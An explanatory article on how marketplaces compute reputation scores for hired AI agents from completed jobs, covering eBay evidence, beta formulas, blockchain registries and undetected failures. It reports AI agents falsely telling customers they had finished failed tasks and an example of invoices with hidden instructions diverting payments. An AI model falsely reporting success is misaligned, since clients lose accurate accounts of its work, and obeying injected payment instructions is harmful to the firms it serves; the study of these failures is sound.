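# Reputation scores for AI agents based on completed transactions, and how they complement adversarial testing

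## What is a transaction-based reputation for an AI agent, and why would anyone want one as well as tests?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and tools to carry out tasks. It might read email, query a database, run code or send a payment, often without a person approving each step. Some agents now do this work for hire, and marketplaces have begun to rate them. A transaction-based reputation score is a number, or a small set of numbers, that a marketplace computes from an agent's past jobs to help clients decide whether to hire it.

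Clients can also draw on adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent fail or cause harm, usually before its release. Such testing matters because agents can take autonomous actions with real-world effects, and attackers may be able to hijack them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made both points about agents in a request for public comment (CAISI, 2026).

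### Who hires agents

The client can be a person, a firm or another agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes people who delegate to agents, agents that delegate to other agents, and agents that delegate to people, and expects a much larger share of delegation to be between agents in future. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a chain of purchases made without a human. One robot pays a second robot to do a task that happens to be near the second. Before accepting, the second robot pays an online agent for information on whether the price is fair. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes a shift from tools that assist a user to workers that trade with people and each other. Its simulated marketplace, in which agents bid for jobs and train new skills, produced patterns familiar from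 human labour markets.

A hired agent normally has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and gains from its earnings. A transaction, or job, is a single engagement, from the client's request to delivery, payment, refusal or dispute.

The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened one such marketplace, OKX AI, on 30 June 2026. Agents on it hire and pay each other, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). It is aimed at developers who build AI applications and solo entrepreneurs who want to automate parts of a business. Fifty service providers had tried it in a closed beta, as The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* reports. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) describes two payment methods. For complex work, a third party or a program holds the payment in escrow until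 the work is accepted. For standardised services, the client pays instantly for each call. Each agent has one lasting identity, which accumulates reputation from both kinds of work. These reports cover the launch, so they describe what OKX built but not how well the resulting scores predict anything.

### The buyer's problem

Unlike a shopper, who can check a plate for cracks before buying it, a firm that wants an agent to process its invoices cannot inspect the work before hiring the agent, because the work does not exist yet.

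Public documentation gives buyers limited help. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 of the most widely used agents, starts from the premise that there are no clear answers to basic questions, such as who develops the most impactful agents and in which fields people use them. Buyers of little-known agents presumably have even less information.

George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons" (bad used cars) gave the standard economic account of what happens when buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones. Buyers offer only what an average seller's goods are worth, which is too little for the best sellers, so those sellers leave. The average then drops, buyers lower their offers again, and more good sellers leave. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) applied the argument to online trade, where sellers may work from home and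 almost no buyer knows their standing in the community.

A public history of past sales can slow or stop this slide by giving strangers some information about whom they are dealing with. It also gives the seller a reason to behave honestly, since cheating one customer puts off many later ones. This incentive works only if a good reputation brings in at least what it costs to build, and if losing it costs more than the seller can gain by cheating. With agents, the incentive falls on the operator, who collects the earnings.

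### What a good record was worth on eBay

eBay, the online auction site, developed the best-known system for collecting such histories. When Resnick and colleagues studied it, only the buyer and seller in a completed auction could rate each other, and each could give a score of +1, 0 or −1 and add a line of text. eBay subtracted the number of distinct users who had rated a seller negatively from the number who had rated the seller positively, and showed the result on each of the seller's listings. Every new account started at zero, including one that an existing seller opened under a new name. Doing this to escape a bad record is called whitewashing.

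Researchers had already tried about 15 times to measure what a good score was worth, nearly always by comparing prices across sellers with different scores. Most of these studies found that the score had some effect. But sellers with long records have also had time to learn to write good listings, and they may answer questions faster or stock better goods. Comparing sellers cannot easily separate the effect of the score from the effects of these other advantages.

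Resnick and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using one seller throughout. John Swanson, a team member who sold vintage postcards on eBay, had a net score above 2,000, with one negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and prepared 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. One lot in each pair, chosen at random, went on sale under his established account and the other under a new one. The two lots had the same starting price but were listed in different weeks, with slightly different layouts, so that buyers would not notice the pairing. Packing, shipping and correspondence were the same for all lots. The team later dropped two pairs that Swanson had accidentally listed at different starting prices, which left 198.

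The established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts 56%. Taking price and unsold lots together, the team estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller. The estimate is loose, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% less to about 19% more, and it is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test. Of the 137 people who bid on the established account's lots, 23 had left feedback for Swanson before the experiment, compared with 13 of the 121 who bid on the new accounts' lots. The team concedes that personal experience with Swanson, rather than the public score, could explain some or all of the premium.

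The 8.1% is the premium buyers paid for a good record. It doesn't measure how well a record predicts good service, because the same dealer sold every lot with the same care, and buyers who paid extra for the record got nothing extra in return. The paper has some other evidence on how well records predict service.

The team planted one or two negative comments on three of the new accounts and listed 35 more matched pairs, with one lot from an account with a complaint and the other from an account without. The accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and the clean ones sold 16, so there was no detectable difference. Yet early complaints do carry information. In a day's worth of eBay transactions from 1999, among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71% of sales led to a neutral or negative rating if the seller had no such ratings before, compared with 2.50% if the seller had exactly one. The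 team's best guess is that buyers in the experiment missed this warning because they looked only at the net score on the listing, which a single complaint barely changes, and did not click through to the details.

### From sellers to agents

Ratings for agents follow the same pattern, but so far they are fairly simple. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examines Agentverse, a platform that lists agents for hire, and calls its reputation system rudimentary. A search on the platform returns each agent's number of interactions and a single star rating.

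*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) distinguishes the level of a reputation (how favourable the ratings are) from its maturity (how much evidence lies behind them). An average of 4.9 stars from eight jobs is weaker evidence than the same average from eight thousand. In the paper's economic model, both a higher level and a longer history bring an agent more business. The paper also describes how quickly the technical parts have arrived. A protocol named x402, which lets software pay for online services in stablecoins (digital tokens that usually track the dollar), launched in May 2025. ERC-8004, a proposal for public registries of agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain, followed in August 2025, and a companion proposal for escrow, ERC-8183, in February 2026.

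A client can't decide whether to hire an agent from its reputation score alone. In the paper on delegation, Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that each client sets for a given job. The same agent can meet one client's threshold for sorting receipts but not another's for moving money.

### Ordinary use and deliberate attack

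A reputation score is based on an agent's production record, the history of its real jobs and their outcomes after release. The market determines the mix of tasks, clients and conditions in those jobs, and engineers call this mix the operational profile. The record therefore shows how often jobs go wrong in ordinary use, or at least how often anyone reports that they did.

In an adversarial test, testers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, such as a forged document or one with a hidden instruction. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. It measures how the agent behaves under attack, but not how often attacks happen. Measuring that requires the exposure rate, which is the share of real jobs in which the agent meets an attack.

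AI developers deal with the same distinction when they test their own models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that developers have tested models before release both to see how they respond in rare, difficult situations and to predict how often they will misbehave once people are using them. To make that prediction, OpenAI has started to replay ordinary past conversations, with the new model writing the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared this method with difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the replay correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13.

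Replaying ordinary use can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a run of one million, and OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests and other targeted work for failures that rare. Most of these results come from a chatbot answering its users. Attackers have more reason to target an agent that handles money for strangers, so the gap between its ordinary jobs and its worst ones may well be wider.

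### An agent that processes invoices

An example with invented figures shows the contrast. An operator offers an agent that processes supplier invoices for client firms. The agent checks each invoice against the order, then either pays the supplier or sets the invoice aside for a person to review. Each invoice is one job, for which the operator charges a small fee. Most mistakes, such as putting an expense in the wrong category, cost little to fix. A severe failure is one whose cost far exceeds the price of the job. For this agent, the obvious example is a large payment to a fraudster's account.

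Before release, the operator ran the agent through 400 simulated ordinary jobs without a severe failure. Testers also attacked it 500 times, for instance with invoices containing hidden instructions to pay a different account. Ten attacks succeeded, an attack success rate of 2%. Since release, the agent has completed 1,200 jobs. Clients disputed 6 of them, or 0.5%, and none was a severe failure.

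A firm thinking of hiring this agent could find very little wrong in its record but ten successful attacks in its test report. The 0.5% is a share of real jobs and the 2% is a share of attacks, so the firm can't compare them directly. It also doesn't know how many of the 1,200 invoices, if any, came from someone trying to cheat. It still has to decide whether the record on 1,200 jobs outweighs the ten successful attacks.

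## How is a score computed from completed transactions?

A reputation score starts from a log of jobs. For each job, a marketplace can record the client, the agent, the price, the order and delivery times, the outcome, and some evidence of what the agent delivered. For the invoice agent, one entry might hold the client firm's name, the fee, two timestamps, the word "accepted" or "disputed", and a copy of the payment instruction. A formula then turns the log into a score. Its designer decides which entries count and how much weight each one gets, and these decisions can change the score a great deal.

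### Who keeps the log

A marketplace can keep the log in its own database, as eBay did with its ratings. Clients then have to trust the marketplace's owner not to invent good reviews or delete bad ones. *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a guide from Quicknode, which sells access to blockchains, argues for a public ledger for this reason.

A public ledger such as the Ethereum blockchain is a database copied across many computers. Anyone can read it or add to it, but nobody can quietly change an old entry. Each entry carries the address (in effect, the account number) of whoever submitted it, so outsiders can recompute a score from the raw entries. But the ledger only proves which address submitted each entry. The entry may still be false, and the address may not belong to a real customer. Longer evidence is usually stored elsewhere, with only a link on the ledger, and Quicknode warns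 that ordinary web links stop working or start pointing to something else.

### Payments on a public ledger

Three open designs, x402, ERC-8004 and ERC-8183, each supply part of such a log.

x402 puts a payment inside an ordinary web request. It takes its name from 402, a long-unused web status code that means "payment required". A client asks a server for a service, and the server replies with the code and a price. The client repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The server checks the payment, settles it on a ledger, and returns the result with a receipt. According to Polygon, a blockchain network that supports x402, the client doesn't need to sign up for an account first. The server can hand the checking and settling to an outside service called a facilitator, such as the one that Coinbase runs.

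*Introducing x402 V2* (Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson, 2025) reported over 100 million payments in x402's first months of use. A payment record shows who paid whom, how much and when, but not what the client got for the money. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* adds that even specialised tools have trouble telling x402 payments from other transfers, or matching them to finished work.

### Identity and feedback records

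ERC-8004 (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposal with three registries, for agents' identities, their reputations and independent checks of their work. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token and a link to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. The owner can transfer the token, and the agent's history goes with it.

The reputation registry collects feedback. The table shows the fields of one record, with invented entries for the invoice agent.

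| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent number | The agent under review | 4017 |
| Client address | The account that submitted the feedback | A client firm's account |
| Feedback index | The position of this record among the client's records on this agent | 12 |
| Value and decimals | A number and the place of its decimal point | 9950 and 2, meaning 99.50 |
| Two tags | Labels for what the number measures | "successRate" |
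| Endpoint | The web address of the service | The agent's invoice service |
| File link and fingerprint | An optional longer report, and a code that reveals later changes to it | A report on the month's invoices |

The record has no field for a price or a job number. A client can put a proof of payment in the linked file but doesn't have to, as Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* The registry accepts feedback from any address except those of the agent's owner and operators. In an earlier version of the specification, on a site for Ethereum standards, a client could leave feedback only if the agent had signed a permission for that client when accepting the task. This tied feedback more closely to jobs, but it also gave agents some say over who could complain about them.

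So whoever computes a score from these records must check separately that a transaction took place. One record, in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), gives an agent 100 for "helpful", but its comment praises a reputation system and doesn't mention any job.

Because tags can be chosen freely, an agent's values can also be in different units. One example in SATI's guide records a response time of 560 milliseconds as 560, and another records revenue of $560 as 560 too. A program that averaged all of an agent's values would mix milliseconds with dollars.

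### Jobs with escrow

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, comes closer to a log of actual jobs. It gives each job a client, a provider and an evaluator. If a firm hired the invoice agent this way, the steps would be as follows.

1. The firm creates the job, with a description, a deadline and the name of the evaluator. The job is now "open".
2. The two sides agree a price and the firm pays it into escrow, which makes the job "funded".
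3. The agent processes the invoice and submits a fingerprint of its work. The job is "submitted".
4. The evaluator accepts the work, and the agent gets the money ("completed"), or refuses it, and the firm gets a refund ("rejected"). If nobody decides before the deadline, the firm can also reclaim its money, and the job ends as "expired".

The evaluator can be a third party, a program or the client itself, and its decision can't be appealed. Crapis and colleagues recommend treating a completed job as a positive signal about the provider and a rejected one as negative or neutral, depending on who rejected it and why. An expired job could count slightly against the provider for not submitting work, or against the client for not evaluating it, and they leave that choice to each marketplace.

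If 50 further invoices had expired because clients forgot to respond, the marketplace could calculate the agent's success rate as 99.5% by ignoring them or 95.5% by counting them as failures.

### Two basic formulas

The simplest score is the success ratio, the number of good jobs divided by the total number of jobs. The invoice agent has 1,194 good jobs and 6 disputed ones, so its ratio is 1,194/1,200, or 0.995. But a new agent that has done only one job, and done it well, has a ratio of 1 and would rank above the invoice agent.

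Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that avoids this:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The invoice agent now gets 1,195/1,202, or about 0.994. The agent with one good job gets 2/3, and an agent with no jobs gets 1/2.

The extra numbers come from probability theory. Suppose an agent does each job well with some fixed but unknown probability p. Before it has done any jobs, the formula treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Once there is a record, each value is weighted by how probable it makes that record, which is proportional to p^good × (1 − p)^bad. This gives a curve called a beta distribution, and the score is its average. This is equivalent to starting every agent off with one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad job, which affect a newcomer's score a lot but hardly change it after 1,200 real jobs.

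The formula can also handle partial satisfaction, so a half-satisfied client can add 0.5 to both the good and bad totals. Jøsang and Ismail then rescale the result to run from −1 to 1, which would give the invoice agent 0.988. The scale needs to appear next to the score, or a client could mistake the change of scale for a worse record.

### The amount of evidence needs its own number

The beta score lowers the ranking of agents with short histories, but it does so by combining success rate and amount of evidence into one figure. An agent with ten good jobs and no bad ones scores 11/12, or about 0.917. An agent with 1,099 good jobs and 99 bad ones gets the same score, 1,100/1,200. The second agent is known to fail about one time in twelve, but ten jobs are too few to estimate the first agent's failure rate reliably. A client might reasonably try the first on a small job and keep the second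 away from anything important.

*A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) separates performance from the amount of evidence by reporting both a probability and a certainty. The certainty measures how far the evidence has moved the curve for p from its initial flat line. It is 0 with no evidence and approaches 1 as consistent evidence builds up. Under this definition, one good job gives a certainty of 0.25, ten give about 0.72, and the invoice agent's record gives about 0.98. Gatta and colleagues separate the level of a reputation from its maturity in their model for the same reason.

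Some designers combine an agent's average rating and the amount of feedback it has into one score. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension of ERC-8004, multiplies the average by a factor that rises from one half for a single piece of feedback to a maximum of 1 at 1,024 pieces. An agent with one perfect rating therefore gets the same score, before bonuses and penalties, as an agent whose 1,024 ratings average 50 out of 100. Showing the client both the average and the count would be easy. The count alone is still only a rough guide, and working out how much reliability a record of a given length can demonstrate takes further statistics.

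### Giving old jobs less weight

The beta formula gives a job from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. This makes sense if the agent's behaviour never changes, as the basic model assumes (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). Jøsang and Ismail offer a "forgetting factor" for when it does change. After each job, the marketplace multiplies the running totals of good and bad jobs by a number λ between 0 and 1, then adds the new result. With λ = 0.99, the latest job has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.99, and the one before that about 0.98.

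With forgetting, the order of events affects the score. If the invoice agent's six disputes came from its first six jobs, they have almost no weight left, and the score is 0.990. If they came from its six most recent jobs, the score is 0.933. Without forgetting, the score is 0.994 in both cases.

Forgetting also puts a ceiling on the score. With λ = 0.99, the weights can never add up to more than 100 jobs, so even an agent that never fails cannot score above 101/102, or about 0.990. With λ = 0, only the last job counts and the ceiling is 2/3. Wang and colleagues explain that a low factor follows recent behaviour closely but discards evidence that would make the estimate more accurate. They propose adjusting the factor automatically according to how much the agent's behaviour varies.

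Decay rewards agents that are doing well now and lets an agent with a bad start recover without changing its name. It also gives good agents a reason to keep working carefully, because their old successes fade too. But Jøsang and Ismail's factor counts jobs rather than time, so an agent that did its last job a year ago keeps its score. *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by updating scores at regular intervals and letting an inactive participant's score drift towards a preset value.

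### Giving large jobs more weight

Jøsang and Ismail also suggest weighting feedback by the value of the transaction, so that many low-value jobs cannot outweigh a few high-value ones. However, this can let one large job dominate an agent's score.

Suppose the marketplace weights each job by the size of its invoice, and that 1,199 of the invoice agent's 1,200 invoices were for $1,000 and one was for $500,000. If all six disputes concerned $1,000 invoices, 99.6% of the weighted record is good. If one of the six concerned the $500,000 invoice, the figure falls to 70.3%. It would fall just as far if that dispute were about something minor, such as an expense in the wrong category, because the weight reflects the size of the job and not the size of the mistake.

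A common remedy is to weight by the logarithm of the value, which grows much more slowly than the value itself. Kolonin and colleagues include this as an option, using the formula log10(1 + value). With it, the two figures become 99.5% and 99.4%. This solves the problem, but the large invoice now hardly affects the score.

The score also depends on which value is used. ERC-8183 logs the price of the job, which for the invoice agent is a small fee. But the client could lose the amount of the invoice, which a score based on fees would not reflect.

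Kolonin and colleagues tested value weighting in a simulated market with 1,000 participants over six months. A fifth of them were scammers, who posed as customers and praised each other's fake businesses. Scammers made ten times as many purchases a day as honest participants, but smaller ones. With middling settings, when honest purchases were on average 100 times larger, every participant above the cut-off was honest, and 97% of the honest participants cleared it. When honest purchases were only ten times larger, 17% of those above the cut-off were scammers, and 44% of the honest participants fell below it. Scammers then received 0.08% of honest spending, slightly more than the 0.06% they received with no reputation system, and some other settings pushed their share above 1%. Value weighting protects buyers by making fake praise expensive, so it works less well when scammers can afford purchases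 closer to normal size.

Another option is to give more weight to feedback from clients who have a good reputation. Jøsang and Ismail provide a formula for this. Kolonin and colleagues left this weighting out of their simulation because most buyers in a typical online market never sell anything and so have no reputation.

### Keeping kinds of work apart

An agent can be good at one task and poor at another. Suppose 1,140 of the invoice agent's jobs were domestic invoices, two of which were disputed, and the other 60 were foreign-currency invoices, four of which were disputed. Its beta score is 0.997 for domestic invoices and 0.919 for foreign-currency invoices. The overall score of 0.994 describes its domestic work fairly well but would mislead a firm that mostly buys from abroad.

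Separate scores reward agents that specialise, and they stop an agent from using easy jobs to win trust for hard ones. In the simulation by Kolonin and colleagues, scores distinguished honest sellers by quality much better within a category of goods than across the whole market. However, splitting the record leaves less evidence for each score. The 0.919 is based on only 60 jobs, and a finer split, by currency for example, might leave a handful in each group.

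The tags in ERC-8004 can also separate aspects of a single job. Quicknode's guide gives the example of an agent that writes code and gets 90 for quality but 40 for cost. Clients who care only about quality can look at just the quality score.

### How one agent got 43 points

Quicknode runs a website that lists agents from the ERC-8004 registries and scores each from 0 to 100. Its *Reputation formula (v1.3)* calculates the score from three parts on networks with no validation registry. Quicknode's *AgentEscrow* page from May 2026 shows the score of an agent that advertises an escrow service for other agents.

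| Part | What it measures | AgentEscrow | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Average of the ratings that count | 30 | 0.5882 | 17.6 |
| Sybil resistance | Distinct clients as a percentage of feedback records | 33 | 0.2353 | 7.8 |
| Reliability | Percentage of records that clients have not withdrawn | 100 | 0.1765 | 17.6 |
| Total | | | | 43 |

Quicknode counts only ratings that carry a tag from an approved list, to avoid mixing scores with milliseconds and dollars. AgentEscrow had six feedback records from two addresses, and only one had an approved tag. Its tag was "trust" and its value was 30. The other five all came from the second address on a single day, with tags such as "trustScore" and "longevity". If Quicknode had counted all six, the average rating would have been 67 and the total 65.

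More than half of the 43 points come from the two parts that do not measure how well the agent works. An agent with five records from five different addresses, all with unapproved tags, would get 41 points although none of its ratings would count. Quicknode reports the amount of evidence separately, as a confidence level, and tells readers to ignore scores with "low" confidence. But it bases that level on all the feedback that clients have not withdrawn. AgentEscrow's six records put it in the "medium" band, which starts at five, although its feedback score is based on only one of them.

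There is also little evidence of completed work behind the score. The page marks no record as verified, and AgentEscrow's registration file points to a program on a test network, where developers test software with play money.

Some of the formula's rules would have odd effects on the invoice agent. Suppose that 40 firms sent it the 1,200 invoices, and rated each job 100 if it went well and 0 if they disputed it. The Sybil part, which is there to catch operators who create many false identities, would be only 3 out of 100, because loyal clients each leave many records. The total would be 77. Now suppose that there had been no disputes. Version 1.3 of the formula treats a run of 20 or more nearly identical ratings as a likely sign of fake feedback, and cuts the average to a quarter. The perfect agent would get 33 points, less than half as many as the agent with six complaints. (A further rule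 discards an agent's ratings under a tag if they make up more than 30% of all ratings with that tag. The example assumes that they don't.)

If a client withdraws a bad rating because the operator has fixed the problem, the feedback part improves but the reliability part gets worse. According to Quicknode's guide to the registry, the Sybil part penalises feedback from accounts with little history, but the published formula contains no such penalty.

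### A score without reviews

The marketplace dealwork.ai takes a different approach, and computes its score from contracts on its own platform without asking clients for ratings. *Introducing the Economic Alignment Score*, its announcement, gives four parts:

- the share of contracts that the agent completed or got paid for (40%);
- the share of escrow payments that went through without a dispute or refund (30%);
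- the share of the agent's bids for work that clients accepted (20%);
- the share of time that the agent was online (10%).

This avoids relying on reviews, which few clients leave, and, unlike Quicknode's formula, it ties the score to contracts on the platform. But outsiders can't check the score against a public log, and the company's own example doesn't match its stated weights. Under those weights, an agent with 90% of contracts completed, no escrow problems, 40% of bids accepted and perfect uptime would get 36 + 30 + 8 + 10 = 84 points, which dealwork.ai would call "excellent". The announcement gives it 73, or "good".

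The parts reward different things. An agent can raise its share of accepted bids without doing better work, by charging less or by bidding only for jobs it is sure to get. If the invoice agent had 40% of its bids accepted and was always online, it would get 88 points, compared with 77 from Quicknode's formula for the same 1,200 jobs. A client who saw both scores could not tell from them that the difference comes from the formulas. Most of the 88 points come from the first two parts, which count a job as a success if the client paid and did not complain.

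## Does a completed transaction show that the work was good?

Suppose the invoice agent pays a supplier's invoice that someone at the client firm had already paid by hand a week earlier. The agent's fee goes through. The firm accepts the job because the amount and account number match the order, and it would give five stars if asked. But the work was wrong, because the supplier has now been paid twice. The firm may find out when it next compares its accounts with the supplier's, or it may never find out.

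Payment, acceptance, satisfaction and correctness are separate facts about a job, but reputation scores tend to combine them. An x402 record covers only the payment. An ERC-8183 job marked "completed" also shows that an evaluator accepted the work, and a star rating shows that the client liked it. None of these records shows that the work was correct or that the agent did no harm while doing it.

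### The case against star ratings

In *Agent Reputation Without Ratings*, the marketplace dealwork.ai defends its choice to score contracts instead of collecting ratings. It argues that a star rating reflects the impression an agent made, and that a confident wrong answer can make a good impression. A contract on its platform ends as paid, refunded or cancelled, and a program can read these results without collecting opinions. A contract counts as paid only after the buyer pays real money, although an operator posing as its own client would only be paying itself.

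Evidence from markets where people hire people supports the criticism of ratings. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market for remote work such as programming and data entry. The share of workers who received a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. To test whether the workers had improved, the team trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments became more positive, but not nearly enough to explain the rise in stars, and the team attributes more than half of the rise to inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

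The platform had also begun asking employers for private feedback that neither the worker nor future employers would see. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave that worker four or more stars in public. After ten months the platform started publishing averages of the private scores, in batches that hid who had given each score. The private scores began rising immediately, while the written comments changed little. Fear of retaliation can't explain the rise, because workers could not tell who had scored them low. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to harm the workers' prospects. As low scores became rarer, each one did more damage, which made employers more reluctant to give them.

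Clients may feel less sympathy for software. The team's model predicts less rating inflation in impersonal settings, and Amazon product ratings are more spread out, as it predicts. But an agent's operator may be one person whose income depends on the score, and a client who has dealt with that person might be just as lenient.

Completion data doesn't remove the leniency, because opening a dispute holds up someone's pay and so is more hostile than giving three stars. In the labour market, workers' ratings came from completed projects, so a score based on completion would have counted even the "never again" jobs as successes. The article from dealwork.ai compares an agent that has 40 contracts, 92% of them paid, with an agent that has five stars from four contracts. The first record is more informative, but it is also ten times as long, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of score is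 better. A fair test would compare both kinds of score for the same jobs with an independent check of the work, but the article reports no such test.

### Clients who do not respond

A contract on dealwork.ai becomes "paid" when the buyer approves the work, or when the buyer does nothing until the review period ends and the platform releases the money automatically. The score counts the contract as a success in both cases.

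On eBay, a sale with no rating was a bad sign. Filippas and colleagues quote figures from Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) showing that the median seller had 100% positive ratings, and even the seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%. One reason ratings were so high is that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one, as Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) also note in *Learning from Online Ratings*. Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, instead of by all ratings, so each sale without a rating lowered the seller's score.

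They tested this measure in a field experiment on eBay. For a randomly chosen group of buyers, search results gave more prominence to sellers who did well on the measure, which buyers could not see. These buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again than buyers who saw the usual ranking.

As with expired ERC-8183 jobs, the score depends on how silence is counted. If clients had actively approved 700 of the invoice agent's 1,200 jobs, disputed 6 and ignored the other 494, the agent would score 99.5% if silence counted as success and 58% if only active approval did. Neither figure is its true success rate, because many silent clients are content but busy, and some are programs that never leave feedback. A marketplace could at least record approvals separately from expired review periods, which would take almost no extra work.

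Nosko and Tadelis judged their measure by whether buyers came back, but buyers of agents' services rarely come back quickly. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 136,646 buyers in 90 days of x402 payments. Only 3,656 of them, fewer than 3%, paid for anything in the following 30 days. The paper proposes a rating based on which providers similar buyers pay, and one version ranks a buyer's next new provider first for 23.6% of the buyers tested. The rating can therefore predict what buyers choose, but buyers who can't recognise bad work may all choose the same bad provider.

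### Mistakes that clients miss

Even a client who inspects and approves the work may have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

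Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, participants fixed 28 and handed over the other 43. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers caught more defects than beginners (57% against 17%), but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely delegated.

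The catch rate also depended on the preceding task. Participants caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit the same team's interviews, in which one user described checking less once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. If clients behave this way, they will notice fewer of a fairly reliable agent's mistakes, and its record will make its work look better than it is.

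Expert reviewers often reject work that passes automated tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers overseeing agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. But when the evaluation group METR asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes, it found that they would not accept roughly half of those that had passed a benchmark's tests (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). That estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had in fact adopted. Some of the rejections concerned style rather than errors, and the agents, which dated from 2024 and 2025, had no chance to revise their work. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of the changes were faulty, but it does show that code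 can pass its tests without being good enough to use.

Some harm is invisible to everyone when the client accepts the work. The invoice agent might pay the right supplier the right amount and also send the supplier's bank details to the wrong address. If a fraudster uses those details six months later, the job will already be logged as completed, and the firm may never connect the fraud to it. A hidden bug in a program can surface just as late.

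### Clients that are software

When one agent hires another, the client may accept work automatically, based on tests or an AI model's judgment. Both methods can let through a lot of faulty work. In *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025), automatically generated tests accepted 140 of 245 incorrect code fixes. In 53 of those cases, the tests checked only for an error message, so any fix that removed the message could pass. Human-written tests can have similar gaps. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a widely used benchmark, found tests too limited to catch incomplete work in 4.1% of tasks according to an AI-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to human engineers.

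AI judges vary widely in accuracy. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, compared judges with human labels on 931 attempts by agents to carry out tasks on a phone. The best judge agreed with the human label 90.9% of the time and the worst 76.4%. A survey of robotics, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), calculates from published results that one AI observer passed 61 of 101 failed runs. It also describes a judge that passed 26.1% of failures. After its developers improved its instructions, the judge passed none of the failures on the same video clips, but it recognised only 68.8% of the successes. In a marketplace that used such a strict judge, agents would often go unpaid for good work.

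Agents also sometimes report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failures by customer-service agents in a simulation. In 616 of them, the agent told the customer that it had done the job. This happened in nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of those in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Telecom was the only setting where the customer could do this, so other differences might explain the gap.

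Advani then asked five AI models to tell these false successes from real ones. The best score was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and giving the models the full task specification didn't help. They tended to believe agents that ended with a confident statement. Dealwork.ai finds the same weakness in star ratings. It also affects completion data, because a client who believes the confident statement will release the payment.

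### Estimating the failures that nobody reported

If clients notice and report only some failures, the record shows too few. A simple correction is

true failures ≈ reported failures / chance that a client notices and reports a failure

If an agent has F failures and clients notice each one with probability d, they will report F × d failures on average, so dividing the number of reported failures by d gives an estimate of F. If the invoice agent's clients notice one failure in four, its 6 disputes imply about 6/0.25 = 24 failures in 1,200 jobs, a failure rate of about 2% rather than 0.5%.

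The answer depends heavily on d. The table applies the catch rates from Dissanayake and colleagues to the 6 disputes. Their participants checked code, so the rates are only a rough guide for invoices.

| Source of the catch rate | Chance of noticing | Implied failures | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest task, which involved adding up a member's charges | 75% | 8 | 0.7% |
| All silent defects | 39% | 15 | 1.3% |
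| First round, before participants saw any results | 28% | 22 | 1.8% |
| Hardest task | 8% | 75 | 6.3% |

The correction assumes that every dispute concerns a real failure. If two of the six were unfounded, the estimate would fall from 24 to 16.

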